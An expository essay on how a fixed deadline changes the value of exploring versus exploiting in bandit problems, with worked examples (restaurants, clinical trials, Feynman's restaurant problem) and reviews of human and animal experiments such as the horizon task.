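# How a deadline changes the value of exploration

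## Choosing and learning before a fixed end

People make many decisions repeatedly until a fixed end date. A doctor running a clinical trial chooses a treatment for each patient until the last one. A traveller on a week's holiday chooses a restaurant each evening until the flight home. Each choice brings an immediate reward, and the chooser may also learn something that improves the next choice. Statisticians and decision theorists have studied how to weigh these two effects since the 1930s. A fixed end date raises the question of why the same person, with the same beliefs about the same options, should choose differently when less time is left.

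The traveller can choose between a restaurant near the hotel that reliably serves a decent dinner and another that might be excellent but is probably worse. On the first evening, a bad meal at the second restaurant spoils one dinner, while a good one improves the next six because the traveller can return. On the last evening there are no later dinners to improve, so all that matters is how good this one is likely to be. It can therefore be sensible to try the second restaurant on the first evening but avoid it on the last, even if the traveller's opinion of it is the same on both.

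Exploration means choosing an option, or spending time, partly to learn something useful for later choices. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best given what is already known. The deadline is the date after which no action earns anything, and the horizon is the time, or the number of choices, up to that date. The people making the choices often have no say over the deadline. Bui, Johari and Mannor point out in *Committing Bandits* that companies tend to fix a product's release date well in advance, and that engineers still comparing designs are generally not free to move it.

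### The bandit problem

The standard model here is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns only by trying them. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described it with two coins of unknown bias. A player has n tosses, picks a coin for each, and receives a dollar for every head. Only the total winnings count, not whether the player can identify the better coin at the end. Robbins thought the problem represented, in simplified form, "the general question of how we learn—or should learn—from past experience".

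Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so the literature calls the options arms. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) credits the Yale biostatistician William Thompson with first stating the problem, in 1933, and traces the phrase "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem had so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

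Robbins had already noticed the difficulty a fixed end creates. In a related problem, an experimenter has a fixed number of observations to divide between two populations and takes a preliminary sample to find out how best to divide the rest. A small sample provides little information, but a large one may leave too few observations to make full use of what the experimenter has learned.

A belief here is the probability a person gives to an option being good, and Bayes' rule is the formula for revising it after a new result. Suppose a doctor gives a new drug a 0.3 probability of being good, meaning it would cure three patients in four, and a 0.7 probability of being poor, meaning it would cure one in four. Among 1,000 such drugs, each tried on one patient, the 300 good ones would produce 225 cures and 75 failures, and the 700 poor ones would produce 175 cures and 525 failures. Since 225 of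 the 400 cures came from good drugs, the doctor's belief that the drug is good should rise to about 0.56 after a cure. After a failure, it should fall to 75 in 600, or 0.125.

The average of the two revised beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the doctor's original belief of 0.3. This is true of all Bayesian beliefs, so a person cannot expect a trial to make them more optimistic on average. A trial is useful because the person can act differently after good news than after bad, which requires a later chance to act.

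Berry (1976), in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, describes a conflict between giving each patient the treatment that seems superior and giving the one from which the doctor is likely to learn more. When a new treatment already looks better than a well-understood standard one, using the new one serves both aims. The aims conflict when the new treatment looks somewhat worse on average but might turn out better. Berry's analysis allows the doctor to use the new treatment even then. If enough patients are still to come, it can be right to continue using it through a long run of failures, as long as there was some chance at the start that it was superior.

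### Working backward from the last period

It is hard to work out how many patients are enough by reasoning forward from today, because the value of a trial now depends on what the chooser will do with the result tomorrow, which may depend in turn on the day after. Backward induction avoids this problem by starting at the end. One first finds the best choice for the last period, where nothing follows, and records its value. One then moves back a period and compares the options there, adding each option's immediate payoff to the value already calculated for the situation it leads to. One repeats this step until reaching the present.

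The justification is the principle of optimality, which Bellman (1954) stated in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it produced. So the value of a problem with N stages follows from the value of the same problem with N − 1. The method is still in everyday use. *CC-AOS* (2026), which studies when to stop paying for further observations, uses the same recursion, indexed by the number of observations still available.

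A small example shows the effect of a deadline. A person chooses one option per period and wants the largest expected total. A known option pays 0.5 every period. An untried option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and a single trial reveals which. The person believes it pays 1 with probability p = 0.3.

With one period left, the untried option pays 0.3 on average and the known one pays 0.5. The person takes the known option.

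With two periods left, a trial succeeds with probability 0.3, and the person then gets 1 in each period. It fails with probability 0.7, and the person then gets 0 in the first period and 0.5 from the known option in the second. The expected total is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95. This is slightly less than the 1.0 from taking the known option now, which gives 0.5 in this period plus the 0.5 calculated in the previous step for the last period.

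With three periods left, the trial is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.6. Taking the known option first is worth 0.5 plus 1.0 for the remaining two periods, or 1.5, so the trial is now better.

Nothing about the untried option has changed between these cases, and neither has the person's opinion of it.

With four periods left, an immediate trial is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.25, while taking the known option once and running the trial with three left is worth 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1. Waiting is worse because the person learns nothing from the known option, and so reaches the next period with the same belief and less time to profit from a success. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that for a broad class of problems with one known arm, including those with a fixed number of equally weighted periods, a person who is right to choose the known arm is also right to stay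 with it. A person who plans well from the start therefore never puts off a worthwhile trial until it is too late. The deadline makes a visible difference when an option turns up late, or when two people with the same beliefs start with different amounts of time.

### Where the threshold comes from

The same calculation works for any p and any number of periods n. Take p below 0.5, since above that the untried option is better on immediate payoff alone. A trial costs 0.5 − p in the present period, compared with the known option. With probability p it reveals an option that pays 0.5 more than the known one in each of the n − 1 periods still to come. The trial is worthwhile when

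p × 0.5 × (n − 1) ≥ 0.5 − p,

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(n + 1). At equality the person can go either way.

The left side is the value of exploration, which is the expected gain in later payoffs from what we learn from the choice, before subtracting the payoff we give up now. At p = 0.3, the gain is 0.15 for each later period, and the payoff given up is fixed at 0.2. The gain therefore exceeds the loss only if there are at least two later periods.

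| Periods left (n) | Expected total if the trial comes first, p = 0.3 | Expected total from the known option throughout | Lowest p that justifies a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6.15 | 5.00 | 0.09 |

With 99 periods left, a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough to justify exploring. In the last period, the value of exploration is zero because no choice remains that the information could improve, so the person should compare only immediate payoffs. This last-period result does not depend on p or the other numbers in the example.

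Unlike the unknown option in this example, real options seldom reveal their value in one trial, and they can pay more than two different amounts. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits*, Clayton and Berry studied one known and one unknown arm under much looser assumptions about the payoffs. They used a break-even value, which is the payoff from the known arm at which a person would be indifferent between the two. In their model, this value equals the unknown arm's expected payoff when one period is left, and it never falls as the number of periods left, n, grows. Applied to the one-trial example, their formula gives np/(1 + (n − 1)p). At p = 0.3 that is 0.30 with one period left, 0.46 with two, 0.56 with three and 0.81 with ten. The known option pays 0.5, which is why it is the better choice with two periods left but not with three.

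Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, interprets such numbers as the price per play worth paying for the right to use an uncertain option up to a given number of times and stop at any point. The price depends on the current belief and the remaining time. If the belief stays the same while the remaining time shrinks, the option therefore becomes less attractive, even though it is just as likely to be good. A proof in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) concerns the opposite case, extreme patience, and relies on the loss from early experiments becoming small relative to the later gain as people care more about the future.

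How much the threshold moves when there are many untried options is a harder calculation, but two qualifications already apply with only two.

A deadline discourages exploration only when some options provide more information than others. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two treatments succeeds 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, but not which is which. A success with one treatment is exactly as informative as a failure with the other, so the doctor learns equally fast from either, and the number of patients remaining does not affect the best choice. Berry describes the best policy, which the statistician Dorian Feldman found in 1962: always use the treatment that is currently more likely to be the better one. Starting from even odds, this policy yields 74 percent successes over 100 patients, compared with 75 percent for a doctor who knew the better treatment from the start.

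The one-trial example also assumes that the person sees the outcome before choosing again. Berry worked out the same two-treatment case for 200 patients when each result arrives only after the doctor has treated 100 more. The delay lowers the expected success rate from 74.5 percent to 62 percent. If no result arrives before the last patient's treatment, the rate is 50 percent, no better than picking at random. The value of a trial therefore depends on the time left after its result comes in, which can be much less than the time left when the trial starts.

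### The puzzle of late gambles

All of this makes people more cautious as the end approaches. The traveller goes back to the reliable restaurant, and the person with p = 0.3 and two periods left declines a trial that would have been worthwhile with three.

But people near deadlines are also known for desperate gambles. A hockey team that is a goal down in the final minutes replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. A researcher whose funding is about to run out spends the last months on an idea that will probably fail. Such a move is a last-chance gamble if it is unlikely to succeed and is made near the deadline because no remaining option is better.

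Exploration cannot explain a gamble in the last period, because nothing learned then can be used later. Anyone who gambles then must prefer the gamble for its immediate return. In the one-trial example that would be an error, since the gamble pays 0.3 on average and the safe option pays a sure 0.5. Some late gambles surely are errors, but where they make sense, the situation must differ from the example. The example has a safe option that pays in every period, payoffs that add up, and no competitors.

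A last-chance gamble may be reasonable when a new idea would no longer have time to pay off, because a direct attempt at the doubtful idea already in hand is then the best use of the remaining days. It may also be reasonable when only reaching a target counts. Berry and Fristedt analysed a bandit problem of this kind, without a deadline, in *Two-armed bandits with a goal*. The player wants to build a fortune up to a set level before it falls to a lower one. A gamble may also make sense when a rival is ahead and playing safe would mean losing anyway.

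## What exploration is worth when n choices remain

The one-trial example compared a payoff the person gives up now with a gain that grows with every period left. The same comparison works for more complex problems once both quantities are defined exactly.

Suppose n choices remain, and let m be the highest expected payoff available on the next choice. Someone who takes an option with a lower expected payoff r makes an immediate sacrifice of m − r. In *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018) use this sacrifice to measure how much a person experiments in a given period. It depends on the person's beliefs but not on n.

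The value of exploration concerns the other n − 1 choices. A person who settles today on the best-looking option expects (n − 1) × m from them. A person who first sees the result of a trial can choose in the light of it. Let V be the best expected total from those n − 1 choices after each possible result, averaged over the results. The value of exploration is then

V − (n − 1) × m,

and a trial is better than settling when this exceeds the sacrifice. The value is never negative, because the person can always ignore the result and stay with the option that looked best, whose expected payoff still averages m. With n = 1 it is zero.

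This definition compares running a trial now with settling permanently on the alternative, not with running the same trial a period later. Waiting never helps when the alternative provides no new information, so the comparison with settling is enough to decide whether to explore a single uncertain option.

An example adapted from Rosenberg and colleagues separates the two quantities completely. A machine has four buttons. One earns 1 every time and the others earn nothing, but the player does not see the earnings until the end. A fifth button earns nothing, but pressing it has a one-in-ten chance of revealing which of the four is right. Each press of it sacrifices 0.25, the expected payoff from a guess. If it reveals the answer, each later press earns 1 instead of 0.25, so the value of exploration from one press is 0.1 × 0.75 × (n − 1). That exceeds 0.25 with five presses left but not with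 four. A player who has not learned the answer should therefore press the fifth button until four presses remain and then guess. The player's beliefs about the four buttons have not changed by then, so only the deadline makes the player stop exploring.

### A new restaurant or the best so far

In the late 1970s the physicist Richard Feynman had lunch with his friend Ralph Leighton at a Thai restaurant in Glendale, California. Leighton was deciding between the ginger chicken, his favourite so far, and a dish he had never tried. Feynman worked out when something new is worth trying but never published the answer, and for decades nobody could make sense of his notes. In *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered the notes and proved his solution optimal. They describe the problem in terms of restaurants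 in a city.

A traveller has n nights left and wants the highest total restaurant quality over those nights. Each restaurant has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and one visit reveals it. The best place so far has quality x. Tonight the traveller can go back there or try somewhere new.

A new restaurant has an expected quality of 1/2, so trying one sacrifices x − 1/2. (If x is below 1/2 there is nothing to sacrifice, and the traveller should try a new one.) The new place is better than x with probability 1 − x. When it is better, its quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between x and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. Multiplying these gives an expected improvement of (1 − x)²/2 for each of the n − 1 later nights. Trying a new restaurant is worthwhile when

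(n − 1)(1 − x)²/2 ≥ x − 1/2.

Doubling both sides and then adding (1 − x)² to each gives n(1 − x)² ≥ x². Taking square roots gives Feynman's threshold:

x ≤ √n / (√n + 1).

With 100 nights left, the traveller should keep looking unless the best place so far has a quality above 0.91. The threshold is 0.75 with nine nights left, 0.67 with four and 0.5 on the last night. Suppose the best place so far has a quality of 0.68. Trying a new place lowers the expected quality that night by 0.18 and raises it by about 0.051 on each later night. With five nights left, the expected gain over the four later nights is 0.205, which is more than the loss, so the traveller should try a new place. With four nights left, the gain is 0.154, which is less than the loss, so the traveller should go back to the best place so far.

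This calculation assumes that the traveller tries one new restaurant and then settles. A real traveller could keep exploring, which might justify a trial that doesn't seem worthwhile on its own. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter from the statistician Thomas Ferguson's text on optimal stopping, gives a condition that rules this out. A one-stage look-ahead rule compares stopping now with continuing for one more stage and then stopping. A problem is monotone if, once this comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage, whatever the person finds. Ferguson proves that the one-stage rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a fixed last stage.

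The restaurant problem is monotone, which means that once the one-stage comparison favours settling, it does so on every later night. Suppose x is above tonight's threshold and the traveller tries a new place anyway. Tomorrow the best quality so far will be at least x and the threshold will be lower, so the comparison will still favour settling. On the second-to-last night, the comparison is exact because only one night follows. On the night before that, the traveller knows that settling will be right tomorrow, so settling now need only be compared with one trial followed by settling. The same reasoning applies to each earlier night, back to tonight. An optimal traveller therefore does all the exploring first and never starts again.

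Without monotonicity, looking only one stage ahead can make a person stop too early. In one of Ferguson's examples, the reward for stopping is 1 now, 0 at the next stage and 2 at the stage after. Someone who looks one stage ahead takes the 1 and misses the 2. Looking one stage ahead never makes a person continue when they should stop, because if continuing for one more stage is better than stopping now, the best plan must be at least as good as that.

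The traveller also explores less as the stay goes on because the best restaurant found so far gets better. As Christian and colleagues point out, the chance that six new restaurants are all below 0.5 is one in 64, so a traveller on the last night of a week rarely has a reason to try a seventh.

How quickly the threshold falls depends on how good an exceptional restaurant can be. For other distributions of quality, one replaces (1 − x)²/2 with the average amount by which a new place exceeds x, counting worse places as zero. Christian and colleagues solved three such cases and put them all on a scale where the average restaurant scores 50. The triangular distribution has many good restaurants but none above 75. The exponential and power-law distributions have no upper limit, and extremely good restaurants are more common under the power law. Their formulas give these thresholds:

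| Nights left | Triangular | Uniform | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 59 | 67 | 80 | 75 |
| 9 | 63 | 75 | 102 | 100 |
| 100 | 71 | 91 | 181 | 275 |

On the last night only the average matters, so all four thresholds are the same. With 100 nights left, a traveller facing the power-law distribution should keep looking even after finding a restaurant five times as good as the average. People in experiments also lower their standards as the nights run out, but their decline is closer to a straight line than the one these formulas give. The decline depends on having a fixed last night, because the threshold stays constant if the trip has the same chance of ending after every dinner.

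### When one trial settles little

A traveller learns everything about a restaurant from one visit, but a doctor learns much less about a drug from one patient. The new drug from the previous section cures three patients in four if it is good and one in four if it is poor. If the standard treatment cures exactly half, the doctor faces a one-armed bandit, which is a choice between one uncertain option and one known option. Backward induction gives the lowest belief in the new drug at which the doctor should use it.

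With two patients left, that belief is 5/12, or about 0.42. The drug then has a 45.8 percent chance of curing the next patient, so using it lowers the expected number of cures for that patient by 0.042. If it works, the doctor's belief rises to 0.68 and the drug's expected cure rate to 59.1 percent, which adds 0.091 expected cures for the last patient compared with the standard treatment. Since the drug has a 45.8 percent chance of working on the next patient, the average gain for the last patient is 0.042, which equals the expected loss on the next one. If the drug fails, the doctor returns to the standard treatment and loses nothing further.

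The table compares these beliefs with the ones that would apply if a single patient revealed whether the drug was good.

| Patients left | Lowest belief if one patient reveals everything | Lowest belief if each patient shows only a cure or a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Whenever more than one patient remains, weaker evidence makes exploration less valuable, because the doctor needs more patients to learn the same amount and fewer are left to benefit from what the doctor learns.

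The beliefs in the right-hand column form a stopping boundary. The doctor uses the new drug while the belief is above the boundary and switches permanently to the standard treatment once it falls below. Suppose the doctor starts with a belief of 0.3 and five patients. The boundary is 0.29, so the doctor should use the new drug. If the first patient recovers and the second does not, the results cancel out and the belief returns to 0.3. But only three patients now remain and the boundary has risen to 0.36, so the doctor should switch to the standard treatment.

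When several choices remain, the doctor has to look more than one stage ahead. Suppose ten patients are left and the belief is 0.22. One cure would raise the belief only to 0.46, and the standard treatment would still look better. Since one result cannot change the doctor's choice, looking one stage ahead shows no value in the trial. But two cures in a row would raise the belief to 0.72, and with this many patients left, that possibility is enough to justify starting. Ferguson gives a more extreme example, in which a statistician pays for each observation used to estimate an average. Looking one or two observations ahead gives the statistician no reason to begin, but a plan to take one observation and then possibly continue to the 41st does.

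Bradt, Johnson and Karlin showed in 1956 that the best policy for a one-armed bandit with a known horizon has this form (recounted in Lattimore, 2015, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*). They described the boundary using an index for the uncertain option, which equals Clayton and Berry's break-even value. The person uses the uncertain option while its index is above the known payoff, then takes the known option for the rest of the time.

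Lattimore worked out how this index grows with the number of choices left when payoffs are normally distributed. The index equals the expected payoff plus a bonus for what the person might learn. Suppose single payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 around the option's true average, and the person's uncertainty about that average also has a standard deviation of 1. The bonus is then zero with one choice left and 0.195 with two. Lattimore's fitted approximation gives a bonus of about 1.4 with 100 choices left, 2.3 with 1,000 and 3.0 with 10,000.

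The bonus therefore falls slowly at first and quickly near the end. If the person's uncertainty stayed the same, making the first 9,000 of 10,000 choices would reduce the bonus by about a quarter. In practice, the bonus falls faster for any option the person keeps choosing, because their uncertainty about that option shrinks.

Long horizons also make the calculation simpler. Chernoff and Ray published an approximation in a 1965 paper on sampling inspection. In *Asymptotic Bayes Analysis for the Finite-Horizon One-Armed-Bandit Problem* (2003), Burnetas and Katehakis proved that the best policies for a broad family of payoff distributions approach simple limits as the horizon lengthens. Lattimore's bounds also cover short horizons, where a deadline has the most effect.

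### Several uncertain options

A doctor choosing between two drugs with uncertain cure rates has to track four numbers, the cures and failures with each drug. In a trial of up to 100 patients, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of these numbers. A third drug raises that to about 1.7 billion. Jacko shows that computers can exactly solve two-treatment problems much larger than researchers commonly believe, but each added treatment still multiplies the computation required.

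The statistician John Gittins found that a person can assess each option separately if there is no deadline and discounting is geometric, meaning that each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the same factor, which is less than 1. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 after one period and 0.81 after two. An option's Gittins index is its break-even value under these conditions, and it depends only on what the person knows about that option. Gittins proved in the 1970s that the best policy is to choose the option with the highest index in every period.

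The proof relies on swapping the order in which a person uses the options. Suppose someone uses option A for three periods before turning to option B. Under geometric discounting, the wait multiplies every payoff from B by 0.9³, so the best way to use B stays the same. With a deadline, the wait removes the last three periods in which the person could have used B, when earlier learning about B would have paid off. B's index is therefore lower after the wait, even though the person has learned nothing new about B.

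Lattimore gives a small case in which following the index is a mistake. Two choices remain, and payoffs again have a standard deviation of 1. Option 1 has an expected payoff of 0. Option 2 has a slightly higher expected payoff, but the person is less uncertain about it: the variance of their uncertainty is 1/2, compared with 1 for option 1. Someone who follows the index starts with option 2 if its expected payoff is above 0.082, but the best policy does so only if it is above 0.116.

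At a value in between, such as 0.10, the indices are 0.195 for option 1 and 0.213 for option 2. Starting with option 2 sacrifices nothing and has a value of exploration of 0.118. Starting with option 1 sacrifices 0.10, but its value of exploration is 0.235, so it is better overall by about 0.017. The index ranks the options incorrectly because it compares each one with a fixed payment, while the person's real alternative is the other option.

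The index can still be a useful approximation if one recalculates it before each choice, using the time left. Niño-Mora developed an efficient way to do this in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Niño-Mora's later paper, *Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2011), treats the index as exact for one uncertain option and as a rule of thumb for several.

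In Niño-Mora's numerical examples, a horizon of only a few periods produced nearly the same index as no deadline. These examples discounted later payoffs, so distant periods added little. A distant deadline matters much more when every period counts equally, as with Lattimore's bonus, which keeps growing at 10,000 periods.

The index also performs well in simulations. With two options and 2,000 choices, Lattimore found that it did almost as well as the best policy. In tests with up to ten options and 10,000 choices, it clearly outperformed two popular methods that ignore the horizon. One, UCB, adds a bonus that keeps rising for any option the player leaves unused. The other, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Lattimore says the index's bonus improves results in practice because it shrinks to zero at the deadline, so the player exploits more as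 the end approaches.

### Does exploration always fall as time runs out?

In all the examples with a known fallback, a person with the same beliefs is less willing to explore when less time remains. But beliefs change, so a person who follows the best policy can sacrifice more to explore in one period than in the period before. For example, a doctor might start with even odds that the new drug is good. Giving it to the first patient sacrifices nothing, because it looks as good as the standard treatment. If it fails, the doctor's probability that the drug is good drops to 0.25. Using it again then sacrifices 0.125 of a cure, which is still worthwhile if at least seven patients remain.

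Exploration can also stop when there is no deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues studied people who discount future payoffs by a factor δ and follow the best policy forever. The total payoff they can expect to give up by exploring is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the gap between the highest and lowest expected payoffs. With δ = 0.9 and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is at most 9. These people eventually stop exploring because they have learned enough. A decline in exploration over time is therefore weak evidence that a deadline caused it, unless the study compares people who have similar beliefs but different amounts of time left.

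The rule for people with the same beliefs relies on the person earning payoffs while learning, as the traveller does at every dinner. In *Optimal exploration*, Austen-Smith and Martinelli (2018) consider someone who pays for research into several alternatives and then takes one of them. The person benefits from the chosen alternative only once, however late they find it, so if the research were free, they could sensibly continue until the last moment.

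The threshold rule also assumes that the options stay the same. Suppose a traveller has found restaurants of quality 0.8 and 0.6, and five nights remain. The threshold is 0.69, so the traveller should stay with the better one. If the better one closes, the best known restaurant has quality 0.6, and the traveller should start exploring again. Where quality changes all the time, people have to keep checking because old information goes out of date. A new discovery is then useful for only a short while, so the deadline matters little until it is close.

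A trial is worth less when its result arrives late. Suppose the result in the one-trial example takes d extra periods to arrive, and the person uses the known option while waiting. Only n − 1 − d periods can then benefit, so the lowest belief that justifies a trial rises from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(n + 1 − d), as if the deadline were d periods closer. With p = 0.3, a trial is justified only if at least three periods remain when there is no delay, and at least seven when the delay is four periods.

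When results are delayed, counting how often people choose the new option can also give a misleading measure of exploration. A person might try it once, return to the known option while waiting for the result, and, if the result is good, choose the new option in every remaining period. The new option then becomes more common near the deadline, but these later choices exploit what the person learned from the first trial.

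## Whether people and animals explore less near the end

In June 2021, 215 American college students played bandit problems online for money. Each problem had two or three boxes of red and blue tickets in unknown proportions, and students earned 50 cents for each red ticket they drew. About half the students knew that each problem would last exactly 25 draws. For the others, every draw had a 4 percent chance of being the last, which also gives 25 draws on average.

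As a problem went on, students in both groups became less likely to draw from a box that looked worse than another. An approaching deadline could explain this in the group with the fixed end, but not in the other group, where the expected number of draws left was 25 before every draw. Those students presumably explored less because they had learned more about the boxes.

This is why a test of the deadline's effect has to compare people who know equally much but have different amounts of time left.

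Comparing the two groups of students at the same stage partly does this. In round 20, all of them had made 19 draws, but those with a fixed end had six left and the others could expect 25 more. After allowing for the round, the researchers found no significant difference in exploration between the groups. This is some of the best evidence that people ignore a deadline, although the test isn't very sensitive. Even the best policy seldom draws from a worse-looking box, so a deadline can reduce exploration only a little. The comparison also includes the early rounds, when both groups had about 25 draws ahead of them.

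### One free choice or six

In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues published the horizon task, which gives people the same amount of information before they make different numbers of choices. They had 31 Princeton students play 320 short games, each with two slot machines. A machine's payoffs, between 1 and 100 points, varied around an average that stayed the same throughout the game. The two averages differed by 4 to 30 points. The computer chose which machine the student played for the first four plays. The student then had either one free choice or six, and could see from the start how many there would be.

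In some games the computer assigned one play to one machine and three to the other, and in the rest it assigned two to each. The researchers analysed only the first free choice, because at that point the number of payoffs students had seen from each machine did not depend on whether the game was long or short.

Dictating the first plays also keeps how much people know about a machine separate from how much they like it. People who choose freely from the start mostly play the machine that looks better, so they usually know least about the one they like least. If they then avoid that machine, a researcher can't tell whether they dislike its payoffs or see no use in learning more about it.

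*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the games with one free choice provide a baseline because information has no later use in them. People may still pick the unfamiliar machine because they enjoy the unknown, or avoid it because they dislike uncertainty. Comparing each person's long games with their short ones removes these preferences from the measure of exploration.

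*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* defines the task's two measures of exploration by how choices change from short to long games. Directed exploration is the increase in how often people choose the machine they have seen less of. Random exploration is the increase in how often they choose the machine with the lower average when they have seen both equally often. Neither machine offers more information then, so choosing the worse one more often suggests that people's choices have become more variable.

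Wilson and colleagues found both kinds of exploration. In the long games, which had six free choices, students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average payoff so far was 8 points lower. The researchers expressed this preference as an information bonus, the number of extra points a student seemed to credit to a machine because it was less familiar. The bonus was larger in the long games than in the short ones for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis. Choices were also more variable in the long games for 28 of the students, and this variability declined over the six free choices.

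This is much stronger evidence of a deadline effect than a decline in exploration within a single sequence, because the students had the same amount of information in both kinds of game but explored less when only one choice remained.

In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues repeated the result with a simpler task. Within a game, each slot machine always gave the same number of points, between 1 and 5. The computer sent the player to one machine, and the player then had one, two, five or ten free choices. Across 6,080 games, 40 undergraduates tried the other machine more often when more choices remained. The same happened when the machines gave between 1 and 100 points, although mostly the same students took part in both experiments.

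Directed and random exploration seem to be partly separate processes. The frontopolar cortex study used magnetic stimulation on this area at the front of the brain and found that it plays a causal role only in directed exploration. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults* (2025) used 128 test games per person and found less random exploration in older people. Results from students may therefore overstate how much older people vary their choices when they have plenty of time.

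### Birds and rats

Biologists tested great tits, small songbirds, on bandit problems before anyone designed the horizon task for people. In 1978, Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor published a study of great tits choosing between two feeding places. Kacelnik's thesis the following year continued this work with feeding places that gave food after an unpredictable number of attempts, so a bird had to sample both to find out which was better. The birds came close to the best balance between exploring and exploiting for a finite horizon, as calculated by backward induction.

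A great tit could come close to the best policy without performing backward induction, by following a simpler habit that works well in the conditions of the experiment. Backward induction also requires a horizon, the number of attempts left, and a researcher cannot ask a bird how many more it expects to make.

Changing the horizon gives a more direct test, but Wang and colleagues found very few animal studies that did this apart from Kacelnik's, so they built a version of the horizon task for rats. Each of two feeders delivered a fixed amount of sugar water throughout a game, between zero and five drops. In the first experiment, a blinking light led the rat to one feeder three times. The rat then had one, six or fifteen free choices between that feeder and the unknown one.

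The six rats clearly used what they had learned from earlier games about how much a feeder might give. They tried the other feeder 95 percent of the time when the known one gave nothing, and 28 percent of the time when it gave five drops. But the number of free choices ahead made no clear difference to how often they tried the other feeder. Each rat had played games of different lengths on different days, so changes in its training or weight could have hidden an effect.

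Wang and colleagues then gave four rats games with one free choice and games with six in the same session. In most sessions, each length had its own starting point in the arena and its own tone. This time, the rats tried the unknown feeder less often when they had six choices than when they had one, the opposite of the difference found in people.

The researchers also fitted a model to estimate how good the known feeder had to be before a rat would stay with it. The estimated probability that this threshold was lower in the long games was 96 percent when the light had not first guided the rat to a feeder, 89 percent after one guided visit, and 76 percent after three. The reversal is far from certain with three guided visits, even though the rats played 5,587 games in total. Still, rats that had failed to understand the cues should have shown no difference.

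One possible explanation is that short games made the arena seem less stable, because the feeders' amounts changed sooner. Animals often sample more when conditions keep changing. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the number of drops random on every visit. The rats explored more, but their choices also became more erratic, which had not happened in the short games. The researchers concluded that instability alone could not explain the reversal, and noted that the rats' earlier training may have contributed to the extra exploration in this test.

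### How close they come to the best policy

In the original horizon task, the students' information bonus was larger in long games than in short ones, as it should be, but it was larger than the best policy requires. Their choices also varied at random, whereas a person who calculated perfectly would always choose the machine with the highest combined value of payoff and information.

Some variation may still help a person who cannot work out what information is worth, because it will sometimes lead them to try a neglected option. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, random exploration can come close to the best possible performance if people vary their choices by the right amount. But the extra variation in long games could also come from carelessness, since one choice out of six affects the total less than a student's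 only choice in a short game.

In the simpler task with payoffs from 1 to 5, suppose the known machine gives 4 points. The other gives 3 on average, so trying it once loses one point on average. It has a one-in-five chance of giving 5, which would add one point to every later choice, so the expected gain is 0.2 points per later choice. With five choices, the expected gain over the four later ones is only 0.8 points, so the player should stay with the known machine. With ten choices, the expected gain over the nine later ones is 1.8 points, so the player should try the other machine.

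If the known machine pays 3 or less, trying the other loses nothing on average, and if it pays 5, trying the other gains nothing. If it pays 4, the other machine is worth trying only when there are ten choices. The best policy therefore tries the other machine in three out of five games with two or five choices, and in four out of five with ten. The rats' feeders gave between zero and five drops, so by the same calculation the rats should have tried the unknown feeder in two-thirds of the games with six choices and five-sixths of those with fifteen.

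The table compares these rates with how often the students and rats in Wang and colleagues' experiments tried the unknown option on their first free choice.

| Players | Free choices | Best policy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2 | 60% | 70% |
| Students | 5 | 60% | 72% |
| Students | 10 | 80% | 74% |
| Rats | 6 | 67% | 59% |
| Rats | 15 | 83% | 52% |

The students' exploration rose by only four percentage points between two and ten choices, when it should have risen by twenty. They explored too much in the short games and slightly too little in the longest ones. The rats explored too little with both horizons. This may be partly because they made less use of what they found. On the last of fifteen choices, rats chose the better feeder 83 percent of the time, while on the last of ten, students chose the better machine 98 percent of the time. A discovery is worth less to an animal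 that will not always act on it, but this would not explain why having more choices left should lead to less exploration.

People also respond to the deadline in the restaurant problem, but they lower their standards in roughly a straight line, which leads them to settle too early. Suppose a traveller starts with the correct threshold of 0.76 with ten nights left and lowers it by an equal amount each night to reach 0.5 on the last. With five nights left, the traveller would accept a restaurant of quality 0.62, although the threshold should still be 0.69.

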